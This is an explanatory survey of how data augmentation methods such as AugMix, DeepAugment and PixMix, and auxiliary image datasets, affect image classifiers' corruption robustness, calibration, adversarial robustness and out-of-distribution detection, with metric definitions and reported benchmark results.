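# Data augmentation and auxiliary image datasets in training robust and calibrated image classifiers

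## What is asked of an image classifier, and how each demand is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands or millions of labelled images. The usual test is accuracy on new images of the same kind, and the networks do well on it. They do much worse on blurred or snowy images, on images that someone has altered to cause a mistake, and on pictures of objects that are not on the list.

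Developers can address these weaknesses through the training data. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images, such as rotated or blended ones. Auxiliary images are extra images that developers bring in from outside the classifier's training set to help the training. In *PIXMIX*, a paper on one augmentation method, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) judged such training by five properties beyond ordinary accuracy: correct answers on corrupted or restyled images, resistance to attack, reliable confidence, consistent predictions, and detection of objects from outside the list. Each needs its own measure, because progress on one does not guarantee progress on another. For instance, in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 networks of a single design and found that higher accuracy did not ensure better detection of unknown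 objects.

### From pixels to a confidence

A network takes in the pixel values of an image and outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier has three categories, dog, cat and horse, and a photograph produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier predicts "dog", and its confidence is the highest probability, about 84%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) treats confidence as an estimate of the chance that the prediction is right.

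The probabilities always add up to one across the listed categories, so none is left for "none of these". They depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −1, −3 and −4 give the same 84% for "dog" as 4, 2 and 1 do, although each logit is five lower. High confidence therefore means that one category scored well above the others, not that the picture resembles that category.

### A foggy dog, an altered dog and a fox

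Under distribution shift, the test images show known classes (categories the classifier has learned to name) in an unfamiliar form. For example, a classifier trained only on images taken in clear weather might be tested on a picture of a dog in thick fog. The picture looks different from the training images, but "dog" is still the correct answer. Other examples are snow, blur and a change from photograph to drawing.

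Another picture shows a dog in clear weather, but an attacker has changed its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see, choosing the changes so that the classifier predicts "cat". Such an image is called an adversarial example. The correct answer is again "dog". Unlike fog, the attacker's changes are tailored to a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, explain that corruption tests measure average performance over many ordinary disturbances, while adversarial tests measure performance under the worst disturbance within a small limit.

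The last picture shows a fox, which is not among the classifier's labels. The best it can do is give a low confidence, so that a later step can reject the image or pass it to a person. Flagging inputs that belong to none of the known classes is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

The classifier should label the foggy dog correctly and with confidence, but it should be uncertain about the fox. These demands can conflict, since a fox in clear light may look more like the training dogs than a dog in fog does. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, describes two risks. A classifier that tolerates large changes in appearance may accept more unknown objects with high certainty, and one that rejects whatever looks unusual will also reject foggy dogs.

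Many authors add to the confusion by calling both cases "out-of-distribution". Spratling points out that the foggy dog involves a change in how the images look, and the fox mainly a change in the range of categories. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for OOD detection, makes the distinction by category, so a blurry dog is still in-distribution because "dog" is a known class.

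### The standard image collections

Most of the research uses a handful of datasets. Hendrycks and Dietterich made the C and P variants and asked researchers not to train on the corruptions in them, because the variants are meant to measure how a network performs on corruptions it has not seen.

| Dataset | What it holds |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 or 100 categories; each set has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images |
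| ImageNet-1K | About 1.28 million larger training images in 1,000 categories, with 50,000 more for validation |
| ImageNet-21K | The parent collection of ImageNet-1K, with roughly 21,000 categories (some papers write ImageNet-22K) |
| CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C | The ordinary test images under 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption, each at five severities |
| CIFAR-10-P, CIFAR-100-P, ImageNet-P | Short sequences in which a test image changes slightly, for example by brightening or tilting; ten types of change |
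| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories |

Researchers usually test OOD detection with a second dataset whose categories do not occur in the training set. A CIFAR-10 classifier might be tested on photographs of house numbers, which are easy to tell apart from animals and vehicles, or on CIFAR-100 images, which are harder. The method assumes that the second dataset contains no objects from the training categories, which is false for several popular test sets.

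### Corruption error and flip rate

On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the mean corruption error (mCE) is the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over the 15 corruptions and five severities. On ImageNet-C, the tester adds up the classifier's error rates at the five severities of each corruption and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but the result is no longer an error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50, a standard network design, which means it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. SqueezeNet, a small network, scored 104.4.

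A classifier can lower its mCE by becoming more accurate on all images, even if corruption still adds as much error as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which first subtracts the error on clean images. On that measure, robustness had, if anything, declined from AlexNet to ResNet. Baselines also differ between papers. ResNet-50 with ordinary training has an mCE of 76.7 in their paper, 78.2 in the PixMix paper and 80.6 in *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a method of blending several edited copies of an image, although the error on clean images is 23.9% in all three. A gap of two or three points between methods from different papers is therefore weak evidence, and comparisons within one paper are safer.

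Consistency has a separate measure, because a classifier can give different answers for images that a person would find identical. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames in a P-variant sequence on which the prediction changes. If a dog photograph brightens over 31 frames and the prediction changes at three of the 30 steps, the flip probability is 10%. For sequences of random noise, where the frames have no natural order, the tester compares each frame with the clean original instead. Dividing the flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate, and the mean over the ten types of change is the mean flip rate (mFR). Papers use the name inconsistently, and the PixMix paper also defines the flip rate as the undivided probability. Neither version measures whether the prediction is right, so a classifier that answered "cat" on all 31 frames of the dog would get a perfect score.

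### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change an attacker may make within a set limit. Under the most common limit, the attacker may shift each colour value of each pixel by at most a fixed amount, written as a fraction of the full range. A limit of 8/255 allows up to eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses 8/255 for the CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

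Testers cannot check every permitted change to an image, so they run attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. A typical attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and brings them back within the limit whenever they exceed it. A better attack may succeed where another failed, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, as Croce and colleagues stress, and a poor attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Their benchmark runs four different attacks in turn, each on the images for which the previous ones failed.

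Adversarial robustness figures are comparable only when the perturbation limit and the attack match. The PixMix tests used a limit of 2/255 and a single 20-step attack, which is far milder than RobustBench's procedure. A CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training still misclassified 91.3% of the images. Networks designed to resist attacks do much better, even under RobustBench's harsher test. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry on its leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 93.68% on unaltered images.

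### Calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Guo and colleagues found that modern networks are often poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a small network of 1990s design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an average confidence far above its accuracy.

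Testers estimate calibration error by sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The root-mean-square (RMS) version squares each gap, averages the squares, weighted by group size, and takes the square root. For example, suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 48 right. Its accuracy is 80%, so the gap is 10 points. If it makes another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, its accuracy is 60% and there is no gap.

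√(0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0²) = √0.006 ≈ 0.077

The RMS calibration error is about 7.7%. Guo and colleagues used the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps without squaring them and would give 6% here. Squaring puts more weight on large gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues, in the AugMix paper, also grouped predictions differently, putting 100 in each group, whereas other authors divide the confidence scale into 15 equal intervals. Calibration errors from different papers are comparable only if both the formula and the grouping are the same.

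Low calibration error does not imply high accuracy. A classifier that guesses at random among ten categories and always reports about 10% confidence is nearly perfectly calibrated. Calibration also worsens under distribution shift. In the AugMix experiments, classifiers with ordinary training had an average RMS calibration error of 5.7% on the clean images of CIFAR-10 and 23.0% on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C.

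### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

An OOD detector gives every image a score for how unusual it is. The simplest detector treats low classifier confidence as a sign of an unknown object. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random unknown image gets a more unusual score than a random known one. Suppose two dogs (known) receive confidences of 95% and 70%, and two foxes (unknown) receive 85% and 50%. The fox has the lower confidence in three of the four possible fox-dog pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

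AUROC is calculated without choosing a cut-off, though a working system must have one. It also does not measure whether the images that the detector accepts are then labelled correctly. Spratling notes that a classifier could reject unknown objects perfectly, label all the known ones at random, and still score highly.

FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, does fix a cut-off, but papers differ on which images count as "positive". *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts unknown images as positive. It sets the cut-off so that the detector catches 95% of them, and reports the share of known images flagged by mistake. If dogs are known and foxes unknown, that is the share of dogs flagged when 95% of foxes are caught. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which introduced the NINCO test set of unknown objects,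 counts known images as positive. Its FPR95 is the share of foxes accepted as known when the detector accepts 95% of dogs.

A detector of unknown images can be scored by the share of known images it wrongly flags at the cut-off that catches 95% of unknown images, or by the share of unknown images it misses at the cut-off that accepts 95% of known images. Lower is better on both metrics, and a detector that guesses scores about 95% on either. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that the two metrics are different and use simulated detectors to show how much they can disagree. Two of these detectors have the same AUROC of 84.7%. On the first metric, one scores 61% and the other 46%. On the second metric the ranking reverses, with the detector that scored 61% now scoring 46% and the other scoring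 80%.

The field has not settled on either convention. Many papers after Outlier Exposure follow the NINCO convention of treating known images as positive, including the first *OpenOOD* (2022) benchmark, but its successor by Zhang and colleagues treats unknown images as positive. In 2026, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* treated known images as positive, while *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, treated anomalies as positive. The NINCO convention is closer to practice in one respect, because its cut-off depends only on known images, which a developer has, while the other convention needs a sample of the objects that are supposed to be unknown.

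### How outside images enter training

Auxiliary images can play four different parts, and the part determines what the network learns from them.

A developer can blend auxiliary images into the training images. For example, PixMix mixes a photograph of a bird with a fractal and keeps the label "bird". The fractal belongs to no category and only disturbs the image, so the network must learn to recognize the bird despite it.

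Researchers can also add outside images to the training set as further examples of the known classes, such as more images of dogs under the label "dog". The labels may come from people or from another classifier, and the images may be synthetic.

Outlier Exposure uses the images as outliers, meaning examples of no known class. Its training goal has two terms. One rewards correct answers on the known images, and the other pushes the probabilities on the outliers towards equality, so that a ten-category classifier would give each category 10%. The same images can be used for blending if the training goal is changed. In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues took 300,000 web images that earlier work had used as outliers and blended them into CIFAR-100 photographs, which gave the images a firm label during training.

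Finally, pretraining uses the outside images first. The network trains on a larger collection, often ImageNet-21K with its own categories, and then on the smaller set of known classes. The later training adjusts the internal representation of images that the network learned from the larger collection.

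## Chained and blended image edits against corrupted photographs

Training a classifier on noisy images prepares it for the noise in the training set, but often for little else. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of a ResNet-50 on 16 broad ImageNet categories such as dog, car and chair, each with a different distortion. Every copy beat human observers on its own distortion. But a copy trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) did no better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, although the two look much alike to a person.

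Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. The researchers trained two further networks on eight distortions at once, each time leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks performed well on all eight. On the noise they had not seen, their accuracy was 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and more than 70% for a network trained on that noise. Nobody can train a network on every possible distortion, because their number is unlimited.

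AugMix (2019) applies a wide variety of mild edits to images, none meant to imitate a particular corruption, and penalizes the network when its prediction changes between edited versions of the same image.

### How AugMix builds a training image

Hendrycks and colleagues built AugMix from nine simple edits. Five are geometric: rotation, and a shear or a shift along either axis. The other four change the colours. Posterize reduces the number of colour levels, solarize inverts the bright pixels, and equalize and autocontrast spread the pixel values over a wider range.

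1. It picks three edits at random, most of them with a random strength, and applies the first, the first two or all three in sequence. This makes one chain.
2. It builds three such chains, starting from the original image each time.
3. It draws three random weights that add up to one (from a Dirichlet distribution) and averages the three results pixel by pixel with those weights.
4. It draws a number m between 0 and 1 (from a Beta distribution) and blends the average with the original.

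final image = m · original + (1 − m) · (w₁ · chain₁ + w₂ · chain₂ + w₃ · chain₃)

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and m is 0.4, the final image is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain. With the default settings, every set of weights and every value of m is equally likely, so some training images are almost unchanged and others contain hardly any of the original.

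A long chain of edits can change a picture so much that the object is no longer recognizable, which makes the label wrong. Blending avoids this by averaging the results of several short chains with the original, which gives many different images that still show the same object.

### The consistency loss

The program makes two such images from each original, and the network makes a prediction for each of the three. The training loss has two terms. The first is the usual classification loss L, which compares the prediction for the original, p₀, with the label y. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the three predictions, which measures how much they disagree and is weighted by a constant λ.

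total loss = L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

JS(p₀, p₁, p₂) = ⅓ · [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

M is the average of the three predictions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖M), measures how far a prediction p is from M. It is the sum of pₖ · ln(pₖ / Mₖ) over all categories k.

For example, a classifier with two categories, dog and cat, might predict (0.9, 0.1) for the original, (0.7, 0.3) for the first edited version and (0.5, 0.5) for the second. The average M is (0.7, 0.3). The three divergences from M are about 0.116, 0 and 0.087, and their mean is about 0.068 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all three predictions had been (0.9, 0.1), the term would be zero. It would also be zero if the network classified all three as a cat with equal confidence, because the term penalizes only disagreement between predictions, while the first term penalizes wrong ones. It can never exceed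 the logarithm of the number of categories, which limits the damage from an edit that has ruined the picture.

### Results on corrupted images

AugMix cut the error of a ResNeXt (a relative of ResNet) on CIFAR-10-C from 27.5% to 10.9%. The network's error on clean images barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.2%, so a general rise in accuracy cannot explain the gain. Across four network designs, AugMix cut the average error from 29.0% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.6% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100-C. The best competing method on CIFAR-10-C, mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, averaged 23.5%.

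The improvement on ImageNet was smaller. A ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 80.6 to 68.4, and its error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. Its predictions also became steadier, with the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P falling from 57.2% to 37.4%, and its confidence came closer to its accuracy. Adding training images repainted in the style of artworks lowered the mCE further, to 64.9, but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

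Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a Wide ResNet, another variant, with parts of the method removed.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Blended chains, no consistency loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% | 35.9% |

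On its own, random variety in the edits accounts for almost two thirds of AugMix's gain on CIFAR-10-C. The consistency loss lowers the blended version's error by a further 1.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.9 points on CIFAR-100-C. Adding more blending by combining AugMix with mixup raised the CIFAR-10-C error to 13.3%.

AutoAugment, from 2018, searches for the combination of edits that gives the best accuracy on ordinary images. RandAugment, from 2019, drops most of the search, draws the edits at random and tunes a single strength for all of them. Whether a search helps against corruption seems to depend on the dataset. With overlapping edits removed, the Wide ResNet trained with AutoAugment had an error of 23.9% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 17.0% for random chains. On ImageNet, the searched policy did better than random choice, with an mCE of 72.7 against 76.1.

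DeepAugment varies training images more drastically. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) took networks that normally compress or sharpen images and damaged them at random, for instance by setting some weights to zero or reversing their sign. They then passed each training image through the damaged networks. The output still shows the same object, but with distortions that no standard editing tool produces. The classifier trains on the clean images and two distorted copies of the set, one from each kind of network. Combined with AugMix, the method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 19 percentage points.

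### Which spatial frequencies the network relies on

One way to explain these gains is to treat a photograph as a sum of wave patterns. Low spatial frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies are rapid changes, such as edges and grain. Noise adds a lot of energy at high frequencies and blur removes detail there, while fog and loss of contrast mainly affect low frequencies.

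In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) showed that a network can classify images from either coarse blobs of colour or fine detail alone. A network trained on ImageNet images filtered down to the blobs was right more than 30% of the time. Another network, given only fine detail almost invisible to a person, was right more than 50% of the time. A classifier that depends on such detail will fail when noise or blur destroys it.

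Training on random (Gaussian) noise teaches the network to ignore fine detail, but this lowers accuracy on some other images. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised accuracy on shot noise, a grainy noise typical of dim light, from 68% to 92%, but lowered accuracy on fog from 90% to 72% and on low contrast from 82% to 57%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 96.3% to 93.7%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes a loss of accuracy on clean images from edits that strip a network of high-frequency features.

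Yin and colleagues trained a network with low-frequency noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. If frequency alone determined which edits help, this noise should have protected against fog. They suggest that a network can learn to do without high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images hold most of their content at low frequencies. The frequency account therefore explains the side effects of noise training better than it predicts which edits will help.

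Varied edits avoid most of the trade-off. In the same experiments, AutoAugment raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 86%, with about 95% on both fog and low contrast, but accuracy on pixelated images dropped slightly. AugMix showed a similar pattern when Hendrycks and colleagues added single waves to the CIFAR-10 test images, one frequency at a time. An ordinary network had error rates above 80% for high-frequency waves, while the AugMix network did far better at middle and high frequencies and stayed robust at low ones. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) credits the success of such methods to a mixture of edits that covers the whole range of frequencies.

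The usual edits still give no control over which frequencies they affect. *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) covers the frequencies they miss by adding a wave of random frequency, direction and strength to each colour channel. The waves leave unnatural stripes across the whole image, so the network keeps separate internal statistics for the striped images while training on them alongside normally edited ones. With AugMix as the normal editing, adding the waves raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 61.6% to 66.0%. By the researchers' count, using the waves in place of AugMix's consistency loss also reduces computation from three times that of standard training to twice.

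### When training edits resemble the test corruptions

AugMix is meant to prepare a classifier for corruptions it has never met, so it excludes edits that overlap with ImageNet-C. It leaves out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of the image), and it uses no noise or blur. But some of its remaining operations still resemble the corruptions. Autocontrast and equalize both change an image's contrast, and a picture blended with a shifted copy of itself looks much like a picture with motion blur. AugMix's two largest gains on ImageNet were on these corruptions. The error relative to AlexNet fell from 79 to 58 for contrast and from 84 to 66 for motion blur.

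Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, investigated how much of the benefit of training on edited images comes from the edits' resemblance to the test corruptions. They first trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each on images made by overlaying the results of one type of edit, and tested them on motion blur. Although no training set contained motion blur, the networks trained on geometric edits beat the ordinary network by a wide margin. Those trained on colour edits showed no gain.

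The minimal sample distance measures how closely a training method's edits resemble a corruption. An ordinary network processes a set of images before and after an edit or corruption, and the average change in its last hidden layer is the signature, f. The minimal sample distance is the distance from the corruption's average signature to the nearest signature among 100,000 edits that the method produces.

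MSD = min over edits a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

Here c stands for random instances of the corruption. The measure uses the nearest edit, not the average one, because a few relevant examples are enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (also called salt-and-pepper noise), the error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture.

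The researchers trained a network on each of the 512 subsets of the nine AugMix edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, networks whose training edits were closer to the corruption made fewer errors on it, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because the signature captures it poorly.

This may also explain why two leave-one-out experiments had such different results. Geirhos and colleagues' networks failed on the noise missing from their training. Yin and colleagues trained on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions they could reproduce except the one under test, and reached 90% accuracy on impulse noise, against 54% for an ordinary network. Their training set still contained shot noise and speckle noise, two other grainy corruptions. For fog, the same procedure gave almost no benefit (90.6% against 90.0%).

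A correlation could have other causes, so Mintun and colleagues also built a new test. They created 30 corruptions, including warps, ripples and sparkles, and kept the ten whose signatures were furthest from those of ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. The result is ImageNet-C-bar, and they made a CIFAR-10 version the same way. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50, without dividing them by AlexNet's. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to a square patch of the image. The two DeepAugment rows come from networks that other researchers trained with different settings, so small differences in those rows mean little.

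| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation method helped less on the new, dissimilar corruptions, but the size of the drop varied widely. Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar set Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix keeps about 60%. On CIFAR-10, AugMix's gain falls from 15.9 points to 11.1, so it keeps about 70%. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from sources other than augmentation, such as more data or a different design, showed no consistent decline, so the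 new set is not simply harder.

Even these figures depend on the choice of corruptions. With two of the ten removed, the error is 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix. AugMix therefore gives some protection against unfamiliar corruptions, but less than its ImageNet-C score suggests.

Later work has the same problem. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, from 2021, is motivated by the weakness of AugMix and DeepAugment on some kinds of noise and blur. Its method trains on Gaussian noise of random strength and penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and noisy copies. It improves robustness to other noise by 4.2% to 18.4% over earlier methods. The scores exclude Gaussian noise for fairness, but they include shot and speckle noise, which are similar to it. One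 of the ten ImageNet-C-bar corruptions is single-frequency noise, which closely resembles the waves that Vaish and colleagues add during training, so ImageNet-C-bar is not a fully independent test of their method either.

Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions as machine-learning researchers split data, using one group to develop a method and a dissimilar group for the final test. ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption, so it is easy to fit a method to them unintentionally.

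### From artificial corruptions to natural changes

A corrupted test image still shows the same object in the same scene, but a classifier in use must also handle new scenes, cameras and styles. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. One of the natural tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs of the same categories that other researchers had gathered by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure.

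More accurate networks tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues separated accuracy from robustness. They fitted a curve, β, that predicts a standard network's accuracy on a new test from its accuracy on the original one. A network's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy β predicts.

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on the original test)

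For example, suppose standard networks that score 76% on ImageNet usually score 64% on the new test. If a specially trained network also scores 76% on ImageNet but scores 67% on the new test, its effective robustness is three percentage points. If it scores 64% on the new test, the special training has added no effective robustness.

Robustness training hardly helped on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and several networks with large gains on corrupted images had little or no gain on the new photographs. Some corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but networks trained on blurred images did not do substantially better on new datasets. Only training on far more data helped on several natural tests, and the improvement was small. At best, it reduced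 the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6% to 7.5%.

In the DeepAugment paper, Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the general conclusion and presented natural tests on which augmentation helped. On the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50's error fell from 63.9% to 58.9% with AugMix, 57.8% with DeepAugment and 53.2% with both. Its error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 categories was 7.9% without augmentation and 8.0% with both methods, so the gain does not reflect better accuracy overall. Taori and colleagues confirmed this in their own analysis, which found an effective robustness of 11.2% on ImageNet-R for the combined method. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error.

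Their other tests support Taori and colleagues. A network trained on North American shopfronts misclassified 27.2% of similar images and 56.7% of images of shopfronts in France, where the architecture looks different. AugMix reduced the error on French shopfronts only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. For clothing seen from new angles, at other sizes or partly hidden, augmentation helped no more than its effect on ordinary test images would predict.

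The two groups mostly disagree about which natural changes count. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary sharp photographs, so training with edits that disturb texture and fine detail helps little. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the way its images were selected exaggerates the loss of accuracy. The edits do help with renditions and blurry photographs, where texture and detail change. Mintun and colleagues had proposed the same explanation, that robustness should carry over when the real change resembles the artificial one. They did not test it on real corruptions, but it fits the results of both groups. A developer who expects blurred or grainy pictures therefore has good reason to use AugMix or DeepAugment, but there is almost no reason to use them to prepare for unfamiliar buildings.

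### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Two studies from 2025 compared artificial corruptions with real bad weather, but they tested segmentation of street scenes, where a network labels every pixel, rather than whole-image classification. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, found a strong correlation between networks' average performance on artificial corruptions and their performance on driving images taken in real adverse conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares individual types of corruption. Performance in artificial snow closely tracked performance on the real images, while performance under artificial fog and brightness changes predicted it only weakly. Average performance over many corruptions may therefore predict performance in real bad weather even if some of the individual corruptions, such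 as fog, predict it poorly.

Averages can also hide differences between networks. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested ImageNet networks at seven levels of reduced contrast and found that their ranking changed with the level. A network with the best average over the usual five severities is therefore not necessarily the best on mild or extreme cases.

The AugMix and DeepAugment gains described above come from convolutional networks trained from scratch, whereas many developers now fine-tune a pretrained network. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) notes that this can improve robustness substantially, which may leave less for augmentation to add. Pretraining and augmentation can still complement each other. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), augmentation methods surpassed some much larger models when they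 started from pretrained networks, but not when training began from scratch. This result holds only where the training data contain no spurious correlation, such as a background that happens to go with a category. The large models did well on controlled datasets but often much worse on real-world ones.

According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), augmentation remains the dominant approach to corruption robustness. The paper lists successors to AugMix that mix artistic styles, spatial distortions or frequencies. Testing has also become somewhat stricter. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) combines synthetic training images in altered styles with TrivialAugment, which applies one random edit per image. Its experiments cover convolutional networks and a pretrained vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. They use the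 original C sets and C-bar, whose corruptions are dissimilar to those in C.

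## Blending in fractals and other pictures that belong to no class

AugMix makes each training image from one photograph and edited copies of it. PixMix (2021) also blends in pictures that show no particular object, such as fractals. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted one method to improve all five properties other than ordinary accuracy, because earlier methods often improved some and harmed others. Mixup, for example, improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but made unknown images harder to detect.

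### How PixMix builds a training image

The added pictures come from a mixing set of 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations. A fractal is a pattern in which similar shapes recur at smaller and smaller scales. A feature visualization is an image optimized to activate a neuron in a trained network as strongly as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues collected the fractals from curated galleries on DeviantArt, a website for artists, and the visualizations from the early layers of several convolutional networks.

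1. The program starts either from the original photograph or from a copy with one standard edit, such as a rotation, with equal probability.
2. It draws a number of blending rounds from zero to four.
3. In each round, it picks a partner for the current image. The partner is either a freshly edited copy of the same photograph or a random picture from the mixing set.
4. It blends the two by addition or by multiplication, with random weights a and b (from a Beta distribution).

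In simplified form, the two kinds of blending are:

addition: a · image + b · partner

multiplication: imageᵃ · partnerᵇ

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.6 in the photograph and 0.5 in the fractal, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.4. Addition gives 0.68 and multiplication gives about 0.50. The weights don't have to add up to one, so a blend can be brighter than both sources.

The photograph keeps its label, and the network trains with the ordinary classification loss. The blending is fairly light. If every option in the published outline is equally likely, about 39% of the training images contain no outside picture, and 10% are unedited photographs.

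### Results on the five properties

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with each method. Lower is better in every row except the last.

| Measure | Ordinary | Mixup | AugMix without consistency loss | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 21.3% | 21.1% | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Error on CIFAR-100-C (mCE) | 50.0% | 48.0% | 35.4% | 30.5% |
| Flip probability | 10.7% | 9.5% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
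| Error under attack (2/255) | 96.8% | 97.4% | 95.6% | 92.9% |
| RMS calibration error on corrupted images | 31.2% | 13.0% | 18.8% | 8.1% |
| Detection AUROC | 77.7% | 71.7% | 84.9% | 89.3% |

Only Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on outlier images, did better at detection, with an AUROC of 90.3%, but it left the error on corrupted images at about 50%.

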